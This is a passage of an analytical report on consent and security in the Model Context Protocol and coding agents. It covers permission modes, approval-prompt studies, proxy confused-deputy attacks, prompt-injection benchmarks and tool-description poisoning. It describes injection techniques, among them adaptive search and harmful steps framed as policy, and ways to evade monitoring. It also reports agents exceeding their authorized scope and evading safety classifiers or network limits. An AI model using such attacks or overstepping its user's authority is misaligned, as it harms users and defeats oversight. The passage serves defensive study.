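Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six permission modes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In Manual mode, Claude Code reads files without asking but stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The least restrictive mode skips almost all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated container or virtual machine.

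Sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans now start in auto mode by default, while sessions on Enterprise plans or API keys start in Manual. Earlier versions started everyone in Manual. Users see a notice the first time the new default applies, and anyone who has already saved a different mode keeps it unless they agree to change.

Two developers can therefore connect Claude Code to the same server and send it identical calls, one after a person approved the call and the other after a classifier did, or after no review, since some actions skip the classifier. The server can't distinguish these calls. It is debatable whether auto mode satisfies the overview's demand for explicit consent, because a user who reads the notice and carries on has agreed in advance to a broad class of actions but not to any particular call. Auto mode doesn't breach the specification, though, because the binding text only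 recommends confirmation prompts.

Anthropic says one reason to use auto mode is to reduce prompt fatigue. This reason assumes that people stop paying attention to prompts they see often. The MCP maintainers report a similar attitude among developers of autonomous agents, who see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes.

No mode automatically approves calls to MCP tools marked as requiring user interaction, or to connector tools that the user's organization has set to "ask", where that setting reaches Claude Code. A company could use the "ask" setting to keep a person involved in sending email even when its employees work in auto mode.

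In Manual mode, many prompts also offer a "don't ask again" option. According to Anthropic's page on permission rules, this approval carries over to future sessions in the same code repository for a shell command, but lasts only until the session ends for file edits. Claude Code offers the option only when the prompt can show everything that choosing it would allow. It checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules, so a saved approval can't override a deny rule.

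Saved approvals for MCP tools are coarse. A user can allow one tool or every tool from a named server, but not every tool from all servers at once. Claude Code skips any MCP rule in a settings file that specifies arguments. A developer who allows a mail server's sending tool therefore allows it for every recipient and every text, and no longer sees the dialog that would have shown them. That dialog has to obtain consent to both the call and the data, so with a saved approval the user is no longer asked about either.

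Applications built on Anthropic's software development kit can skip consent prompts in a less obvious way. A developer can write a function, `canUseTool`, that asks the user before a tool call, and can also give the kit a list of allowed tools. The kit approves most calls to listed tools without running the function, so the user isn't asked about them. The kit can warn the developer about this conflict, but the warning doesn't block the call, and the check that triggers it doesn't cover rules from settings files.

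### Per-client consent for proxy servers

MCP sets detailed consent rules in two cases, the one-click installation of local servers (covered earlier) and the use of proxy servers, which give MCP clients access to another company's service, such as a file store. The proxy rules are meant to stop the confused-deputy attack described earlier, in which a consent cookie in the user's browser lets an attacker skip the file store's consent page.

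According to the Model Context Protocol security guidance, the attack also depends on the proxy letting clients register automatically without asking the user to approve each one. The attacker registers a client with a return address he controls, and the authorization code goes there. He exchanges the code for a token and can then use the file store through the proxy as if he were the user.

The user did consent once, to the proxy, but the file store treats that consent as covering every client behind the proxy, including one that didn't exist when she gave it. The guidance therefore requires the proxy to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and to check that list before sending her to the file store. If the client isn't on the list, the proxy must show its own consent page with the client's name, the permissions it requests and the return address for the tokens. The page must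 also resist attempts by other sites to embed it or forge her answer.

Further rules stop an attacker from bypassing the consent page. If the proxy records approval in a cookie, the cookie must identify the client. The return address must match the registered one exactly. The proxy must also create a random value for each login and check that the same value comes back at the end. It may store that value in the user's browser only after she approves, because otherwise an attacker could skip the consent page by sending her straight to the later step.

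The return address is probably the most useful item on the page, though it only helps a user who notices when it is wrong. Under automatic registration a client supplies its own name, so an attacker can use the name of a well-known assistant, but the attacker still needs an address they control to receive the code.

The proxy runs the consent page and stores the answer, so it has its own evidence that someone approved the client, but not that anyone approved a particular tool call. Once the user has approved a client, the proxy will accept any call within the permissions she granted, whether or not the client's host asks her first.

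## Whether approval prompts produce informed consent

MCP calls for hosts to get the user's consent before they expose her data or invoke a tool, and hosts usually do so with a prompt that has an Allow button. Clicking the button amounts to informed consent only if the user notices the request, understands what she is agreeing to, and can refuse without unacceptable consequences, and if the action that follows is the one she approved.

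Suppose the employee's assistant asks to send `report.csv` to her company's auditor. If she clicks Allow while reading something else, the first condition fails. If she reads the prompt but can't tell that the file contains customers' bank details, the second fails. The third is doubtful if refusing means missing a deadline that is ten minutes away. The fourth fails if the assistant attaches a different file after she clicks.

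### Whether users notice

Long before agents showed approval prompts, researchers studied whether such prompts produced informed consent on phones and in browsers. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) examined the list of permissions that Android then showed before installing an app. They surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the permissions during installation. Egelman (2012), one of the co-authors, reported in a talk that 42 percent of the laboratory participants did not know the permissions existed.

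People approve prompts partly out of habit. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Fewer users consented when the wording was polite or the button labels made the choice look voluntary. The researchers concluded that people had learned from years of licence agreements to accept anything that resembled one.

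But users do heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured how people responded to more than 25 million Firefox and Chrome warnings in ordinary use. Users clicked through only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings that the browser couldn't establish a secure connection to the right site, the rates were 33 percent in Firefox and 70 percent in Chrome. Google later redesigned Chrome's connection warning to steer people visually toward the safe choice, and the share who heeded it rose from 37 to 62 percent.

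A browser shows a security warning when it has found something wrong, and it blocks the page until the user decides. Agent prompts appear far more often and mostly concern harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. These rates don't prove that users approve prompts without reading them, because if one request in a hundred is harmful, a user who reads every prompt carefully should still approve 99 percent.

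A more informative test is whether people refuse a request they plainly should. Anthropic tried this with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study and didn't know which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

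Anthropic has an interest in this result, which it published to explain why it was replacing prompts with a classifier. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, so they may have been more careless than developers at work. But that doesn't easily explain why they got worse as they saw more prompts.

Smaller studies have found similar results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of MCP consent dialogs, only 3 of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. People may not realise when they are paying less attention. The 12 participants in the first stage of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) could describe times when they had supervised an AI less closely, but often hadn't been aware of it at the time.

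### Whether users understand

Only 3 percent of the people in Felt and colleagues' online survey answered all the comprehension questions about permissions correctly. Part of the difficulty is that what a permission means depends on the circumstances. A user may want a map to read her location while she looks for a street, but not an hour later. Wijesekera and colleagues studied when Android apps requested permissions in everyday use in *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), and argued that designers could help users make better decisions by taking this context into account.

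Agents' approval prompts often omit context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, an uninformative prompt contributed to the damage, typically by showing a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. These reports can't show how common the problem is, since people rarely report a prompt that caused no harm.

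Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the missing context matters. They assigned 80 volunteers to four interfaces, 20 to each, and every volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set at the start. In one scenario, the user had said the auditor should get only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file it had built from raw invoice rows, and the tool, recipient and file name all looked fine.

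| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and a log of earlier steps added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

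Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the groups were too small to tell. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval that included zero, and the analysis wasn't preregistered. Half the requests were harmful, which would keep most people alert, but participants still approved about a quarter of the harmful ones even with the best interface.

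Users are even worse off when the agent itself misinforms them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6 percent noticed anything wrong. The researchers concluded that an effective warning should interrupt the work and be easy to check, which fits the browser results. An approval prompt's text can also mislead if an agent or a server supplied it.

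Supervision helps with some dangers. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang and colleagues asked people to supervise an agent that used websites with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, the supervisors were less likely to fall for the manipulation than people working without the agent, but they concentrated on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

### Whether users can refuse

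On the Android install screen, users could refuse only by canceling the installation. Much smaller obstacles also affect what people choose. In a field experiment on cookie banners, Lin found that putting the options behind extra clicks strongly influenced users' choices (*Designing Consent*).

Refusing a single agent request takes one click, but considering every request takes more effort, and many users avoid it by approving everything in advance. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips almost all checks.

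Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic figures showing that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. Anthropic interprets the rise as growing trust, but the figures are also consistent with growing impatience.

Refusing an action may not prevent its result, because the agent can try another way to reach it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that users be able to rule out a whole approach as well as deny a single action. Otherwise, someone who doesn't want a file to leave her laptop may have to refuse the upload, the email and the shared link one at a time.

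Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users who reject a plan often just want changes. Still, the difference suggests that people will engage with a request if it comes before the work starts and describes what the agent intends to do.

### Whether the approved action is the one that happens

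In some coding agents, the action that runs can differ from the one the user approved, according to research by Wang that Hossain and colleagues cite. Their design takes the tool, file and recipient from a trusted record of what the agent is about to do, and checks again if any of these change after the user's review. An MCP host can do the same, because it has the final arguments before it sends the call.

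The host can't control what the server does after it receives a call. The employee may approve a call that sends "Lisbon" to the weather service, but her approval doesn't prevent the operator from selling her destination. The server may also have replaced the tool's definition since she first accepted it.

Standing approvals further weaken the link between approval and informed consent. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run any program. A developer who writes a Python rule to get through an afternoon of testing has also approved every Python program the agent writes afterwards.

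### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an agent makes 200 requests in a day, and 2 of them are harmful. The user reads one request in ten, chosen at random, and approves the rest unread. She recognises every harmful request she reads. Each harmful request then has a 90 percent chance of getting through, so she approves an average of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 harmful requests. She has a 1 in 100 chance of catching both.

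Now suppose the host asks her about only 20 requests, including both harmful ones, and she reads all 20. She approves neither harmful request, although she has read no more than before.

| What the host asks about | What the user does | Harmful requests that run, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | Reads one in ten | 1.8 |
| 20 chosen at random, with the other 180 running unasked | Reads all 20 | 1.8 |
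| 20 that include both harmful requests | Reads all 20 | 0 |
| 20 chosen by a filter that catches each harmful request 90% of the time | Reads all 20 | 0.2 |
| The same 20 | Reads all 20 but recognises only half of the harmful ones | 1.1 |

The second row shows that cutting the number of prompts doesn't help by itself. The gain comes from choosing the right 20 prompts, so the user now depends on whoever built the filter. The last row shows that the gain shrinks quickly if she reads a request but doesn't notice what is wrong with it.

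Reading all 200 isn't a realistic alternative. It would take her nearly two hours at 33 seconds per decision, the time people took with the best interface in the study by Hossain and colleagues, compared with 11 minutes for 20. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point about a reviewer who gets 500 requests a day instead of 5, but its results come from modelling, not observation of people.

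### Fewer prompts

A sandbox removes the need for many prompts because the agent can do little damage inside it. The one in Claude Code limits which directories the agent's commands can modify and which internet domains they can reach. It prompts the user only when the agent tries to go beyond those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use. The same cut would reduce the 200 requests in the example to 32, and these would be a better selection than a random sample because each would involve crossing a boundary.

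The user can still consent when an agent runs in a sandbox. She agrees to the sandbox's boundary once, when she has time to think about it, and the operating system enforces it. But she has to understand the boundary, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the approach works only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

Sandboxes also work better for shell commands than for MCP tools. The employee uses the company's mail server every day, so it is on the list of permitted connections. A sandbox that limits only files and domains therefore allows both the messages she wants and those that a stranger's email induced the agent to send.

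### Prompts at consequential steps

Another reply is that the host should ask only when a step matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that current agents typically run a task from start to finish and leave the user to inspect the result, which is too late if the agent has already sent an email. A prompt before an important step would avoid this, if the host can recognise the step. In the invoice scenario, the harmful step looked like an ordinary email to an approved auditor. To flag it, the host would have had to track where the file's contents came from.

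A preregistered experiment tested a filter close to the ideal one in the worked example. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied all 18 actions. Another group was asked about only 10 actions that a model had selected, including all 7 that overreached.

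People approved 46 percent of the overreaching actions when they saw 10 prompts and 40 percent when they saw all 18, so the shorter list didn't help. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since few people would mind an agent calling the airport to confirm a flight. The session took about 11 minutes, so it didn't test the fatigue that builds up over hundreds of requests. But the result counts against the assumption that a user who gets only a few prompts will recognise the bad ones.

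The user decides only on the steps the host asks her to approve, and the people who chose which steps were consequential enough to need approval have made the other decisions for her.

### Policies set in advance

Yan also had a third group set rules for the agent before the simulated day began. These users chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The agent then followed their rules. This should be the clearest case of consent, because users decide calmly and in terms they understand.

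In practice, people mostly postponed the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but the agent carried out more overreaching actions than in either of the other groups. The adjusted blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than when people reviewed every action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

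Yan at first assigned people to the groups at random but put later recruits only into the group that wrote rules, which weakens the comparison. It is also unclear why the rule-writing group approved more. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger.

Narrower rules might work better. *Options, Not Clicks* describes a system in which "Always Allow" applies only within a stated limit, whereas the standard dialog in the study allowed any use of the tool. A user could let the agent email her own team and still get a prompt before it emails strangers. Such a rule counts as her consent as long as she chose the limit and the later action falls within it. "Never" rules are the safest kind, since a mistake in one inconveniences her without putting her data at risk.

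### A classifier that decides for the user

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that interactive Claude Code sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, including plans that used to start in Manual. The classifier described by Anthropic receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The company removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence what the classifier approves. A fast first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower check reconsiders them. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user decides instead.

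In Anthropic's study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 percent), while testers responding to approval prompts refused 143 (14 percent). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and missed 6 that a tester had refused. Both the classifier and the testers allowed 110.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and the sample included only flagged sessions.

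The classifier does less well on the mistakes agents make in ordinary work. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, the classifier let 17 percent through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says switching to the classifier is arguably a regression for anyone who now reviews every action carefully.

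A user in auto mode has at most consented to let the classifier decide, so the four conditions apply to that choice. People can easily miss a notice about a new default, for the same reasons they miss other notices. The choice is also hard to understand. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and concluded that users often have to choose between constant prompts and automatic reviewers that offer little transparency or control. Refusing is easier because a user can switch back to Manual, but then all the prompts return.

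For routine work, a user may reasonably let the classifier decide, because it will probably catch more than she would. She would do better to decide herself on actions she can't undo, with a prompt that shows the whole consequence and appears rarely enough for her to read it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

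## The language model as a security boundary

When a host runs a tool call without asking, or the user clicks Allow without reading, the language model is often the only safeguard that can keep instructions in a stranger's email from causing mail to be sent from the employee's account. MCP doesn't assign the model this role, which arises because the host puts everything it receives into one context and then acts on the model's output.

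### Documentation that takes effect

Suppose a developer writes an ordinary program that displays the Lisbon forecast. She reads the weather service's documentation, then writes code that requests the forecast and copies the temperature from the reply. If the service's operator later adds a sentence to the documentation telling readers to forward their email, the program keeps fetching temperatures because it never reads the documentation. If the same sentence appeared in a forecast, the program would at worst display it. The operator would have to find a bug in the program to make it send email.

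An MCP tool definition also serves as documentation for the model that chooses the next action. The model produces each tool call from the definition, the tool results and the user's words together. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with REST, the common style of web interface, where the developer's client code determines the sequence of calls.

Hosts can mark which text came from the user and which came from a tool, and developers train models to give the user's words priority. These measures make the right behaviour more likely but don't guarantee it. A model also can't ignore every instruction in a tool result. If the user says "do what the client asks in her last email", the user wants the model to follow the instructions in that email. The model has to infer from the wording whose instructions to follow, and an attacker can choose wording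 that confuses it.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) treats poisoned tool results as a separate attack from poisoned tool definitions, because an outsider can plant text in the results of a server that isn't malicious. The possible damage has also grown. The paper cites a study of 177,436 public MCP tools, in which the share that could change something outside the agent rose from 27 to 65 percent between November 2024 and February 2026.

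### From a tool result to the next action

The table follows the stranger's email from the mail server to the message it is meant to trigger. A deterministic check here means a rule in ordinary code that gives the same answer however persuasive the text is.

| Step | What happens | Deterministic check that could stand here | What MCP requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mail server returns the search results. | Remove hidden text | Servers MUST sanitize outputs |
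| 2 | The client receives them. | Check the format and size | Clients SHOULD validate results |
| 3 | The host adds them to the context. | Record their source, or keep them out | Nothing |
| 4 | The model reads the context and proposes a tool call. | None | Nothing |
| 5 | The host receives the proposed call. | Compare the tool and recipient with fixed rules | Clients SHOULD ask the user about sensitive operations |
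| 6 | The mail server receives the call. | Check the token, its permissions and the arguments | Servers MUST validate inputs, and tokens if they support authorization |

Format checks work well for narrow data. If the weather tool declares that its result is a number and the client enforces this, a forecast can't carry an instruction. But an email search has to return free text, and any text fits the schema, including an instruction. At step 6, the token is valid and the message is well-formed, so the mail server has no basis for rejecting it.

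Step 5 is therefore the last good place for a check, because the host has the proposed recipient and can track what outside text the model has read. Gaire and colleagues identify the host as the point where policy takes effect, and human approval there as the main and often the only defence. A host could instead refuse to email any new recipient once outside text has entered the session, though MCP does not require this. Such a rule would block some messages the employee wants to send, but it would still work even if the email had completely misled the model.

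### Tests with a fixed list of attacks

Researchers first measured models' resistance to prompt injection with fixed sets of attacks. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, inserts known injections into the data an agent handles during a task. Several defences did very well on it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. In their automated search, a language model proposed variants of an attack, a program scored them, and the best became the starting point for the next round. The researchers assumed an attacker with large computing resources, so their attack success rates measure how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, not the chance that a single attempt works.

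Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to set trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. As few as 1 percent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks got past them, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2 percent with the fixed attacks to 96 percent with the search. The search also got past three injection detectors more than 90 percent of the time and a fourth 71 percent.

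Many of the successful attacks presented the harmful step as something company policy required before the user's task could continue, rather than telling the model to abandon the task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, and a detector can't flag such text without also flagging many ordinary office messages. On a subset of scenarios, the search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while participants in a contest with more than 500 entrants collectively broke every scenario.

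The conditions favoured the attackers. In the detector tests, they saw the detector's confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. But a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how a defence will perform against an attacker who has time to experiment.

### Current rates

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition on prompt injection with government institutes and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Each attacker controlled one email, file or web page. To succeed, the attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer, which is often all the user reads, also had to show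 no sign of that action.

Attacks succeeded against every model. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 percent of about 19,600. Attackers still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. One attack template, which presented the exchange as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with only minor changes in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

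The attackers could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The competition didn't cover attacks that take several turns.

Those models date from 2025, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist injection. The figures below for Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the Claude Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat.

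| Model | Test | Extra safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 attacks collected by Gray Swan | Off | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same 1,130 attacks | As on the public service | 3.1% on one attempt, 20.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | The same 1,130 attacks | As on the public service | 43.9% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan | On | 8.5% within 15 |
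| Claude Opus 5 | 40 coding scenarios, automated attacker | Off | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios within 200 attempts each |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same 40 scenarios | On | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios within 200 attempts each |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Off | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | On | 57.1% within 200 |

Newer models resist injection attacks better than their predecessors. In the same coding test without safeguards, 7.03 percent of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Opus 5 replaced, with at least one success in 23 of the 40 scenarios. OpenAI reports that in its own automated tests of indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attack attempts, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out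 that the GPT-5.6 Sol figures measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in ordinary use.

The new tests also share a weakness with the old ones. Gray Swan's collections are much harder than AgentDojo's, but they are still fixed lists, and people wrote the attacks against other models. The automated attacker in the coding test practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5. When Opus 5 was released, Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for attacking it directly. Gray Swan has repeated its competition through August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty on production agents, which should give better evidence about whole products.

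How well a model resists prompt injection depends heavily on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment but did badly in a graphical interface. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that browser attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded on 31.5 percent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, the same attacker might still succeed in up to about 2.3 percent of similar ones, since at that rate the attacker would fail in all 129 scenarios 5 percent of the time.

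*INFUSE* (2026), an academic benchmark that includes many older models, reports a much higher figure. A language model judge found that 19.6 percent of attacked runs had gone wrong, and a simpler automatic check found 15.4 percent. GPT-5 often treated the injected text as a legitimate step in the task and followed it alongside the user's work. It finished the user's task in 94.3 percent of attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would usually have noticed nothing.

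A protocol designer can't rely on the best row in the table, because MCP lets any host run any model, with or without safeguards. A mail server has no reliable way to identify which model and safeguards, if any, produced the call it receives.

### Why a low rate is not a boundary

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1 percent success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. The risk is meaningful because an attacker can try repeatedly. A password check that accepted 1 percent of wrong passwords would be considered insecure for the same reason. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1 percent and k at 100, that chance is about 63 percent.

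Ordinary access checks have bugs too, but a developer can find the faulty line of code and fix it. A correct check on the mail server rejects every token meant for another server. A developer who trains a model against a successful injection, however, can't be sure that a reworded version will fail.

The published figures support the objection that attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a set of very strong attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38 percent within ten and 99 percent within 100. In the Opus 5 coding test without safeguards, 200 independent attempts would be expected to break about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke 13.

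The formula overestimates the share of scenarios an attacker can break because successes cluster in some scenarios. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success in half the scenarios and no chance in the rest, the average is still 1 percent per attempt, but 100 attempts at each scenario break about 43 percent of them instead of the 63 percent given by the formula. In the weak half, they break 87 percent. Clustering lowers the average user's risk, but an attacker who can identify the weak scenarios will concentrate on those.

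Detection is a better defense against repeated attempts. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that each further attempt raises the chance that someone notices. Many Anthropic products scan tool results for injected instructions. In auto mode, an attack has to get past both that scan and the classifier.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, and the host detects each failed attempt with probability d = 0.1 and then shuts the attacker out. An attacker who keeps trying until one of these happens has a p/(p + (1 − p)d) = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9 percent, chance of succeeding. If the host detects only 1 percent of failures, that chance is about 50 percent. Monitoring therefore helps a great deal, provided the chance of detecting a failed attempt is much higher than the chance that an attempt succeeds.

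An attacker can also hide repeated attempts. He can practise on his own copy of a popular assistant, where the victim's company cannot see his failures, and send only the version that worked. Attacks that work on one model also often work on others. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 against the other models, the attacks worked 44 to 81 percent of the time. Alternatively, he can send one email to 100 employees, once each. If the attack has a 1 percent chance against each assistant, he can expect one success on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If all 100 assistants run the same model, however, the successes may be clustered, with none on most days and a large share of the company compromised on others.

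MCP recommends that clients log tool use but doesn't require them to look for repeated attacks. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that, in addition to training models to resist attacks, developers should restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text away from decisions about which actions to take.

### A model that stays within the user's authority

The protocols assume that the model will obey its user as well as resist strangers. An MCP server accepts a call because it carries the employee's credentials. This assumes that the model is doing what she wants within the limits she set. A model can break those limits even without an attacker. Agents exceeded their authorized scope in several incidents in 2026. In one, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the incident in an August 2026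 report.

OpenAI has since tested how its models respond to obstacles. After a warning such as an access-denied error, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19 percent. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its other safeguards. Still, refusing one call to a mail server won't reliably stop the model, since it may have another tool that reaches the same data.

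OpenAI also placed the models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in 18.8 percent of cases, compared with 3.4 percent for Astra. Users normally get a version whose instructions include a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask for approval. With that policy, the rates were 8.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0 percent for Astra. Because the policy is text in the context, it works only as well as the model follows it, and a host that relies on it for consent lets the model decide when to ask the user.

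A model can exceed its user's permissions while trying to do what the user asked. When Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it checked. These attempts were aimed at completing the user's task.

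## Tool descriptions as untrusted input, and definitions that change after approval

Unlike a stranger's email, which reaches the model only when a search returns it, a tool definition usually enters the context as soon as the host loads the server's list. It stays there on later turns even if the user never needs the tool, so an employee who adds a free weather service lets its operator keep text in her assistant's context.

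### What the user sees and what the model reads

A server can send the seven fields below for each tool. The Model Context Protocol chapter on tools recommends that hosts make clear which tools the model can use, but does not specify which fields the user should see.

| Field | Purpose | Main reader | How a dishonest server could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | Identifies the tool | Model, client and user | Imitate another tool's name |
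| `title` | Label for display | User | Give a harmful tool a reassuring label |
| `icons` | Images for display | User | Imitate another company's logo |
| `description` | Explains what the tool does | Model | Add instructions unrelated to the tool |
| `inputSchema` | Lists the parameters, each with its own description | Model and client | Add a parameter that asks for private data |
| `outputSchema` | Sets the form of the results | Client and model | Put instructions in a field's description |
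| `annotations` | Hints about behaviour | Host | Label a destructive tool read-only |

If the host shows the employee only the tool's name and title, she approves the tool without seeing the text that the model then acts on.

The November 2025 overview of the Model Context Protocol says that "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations" should be considered untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. That "should" is in lower case. The July 2026 chapter on tools uses a capitalised MUST for annotations but has no equivalent rule for the `description` field, which influences the model far more.

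It is also unclear what distrusting a description would involve. A host can distrust an annotation by ignoring it and assuming the worst about the tool, but if it ignores the description, the model doesn't know what the tool does or when to call it. Honest descriptions also have to direct the model. The same chapter advises that a server that keeps shopping baskets should state in the tool's description how long a basket lasts, so that the model can consider this before creating one. A booking tool's description might reasonably include instructions to check availability first or to include the traveller's full name. A poisoned description contains the same kind of instruction for a different purpose, and its form doesn't distinguish it from an honest one.

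A host developer could replace the server's descriptions with their own, which is practical for a few dozen well-known tools but not when anyone can publish a server. A developer who keeps the server's descriptions can apply the rule only when deciding whether to connect the server, because a host that passes a description to the model is in effect trusting it.

### Poisoned descriptions and schemas

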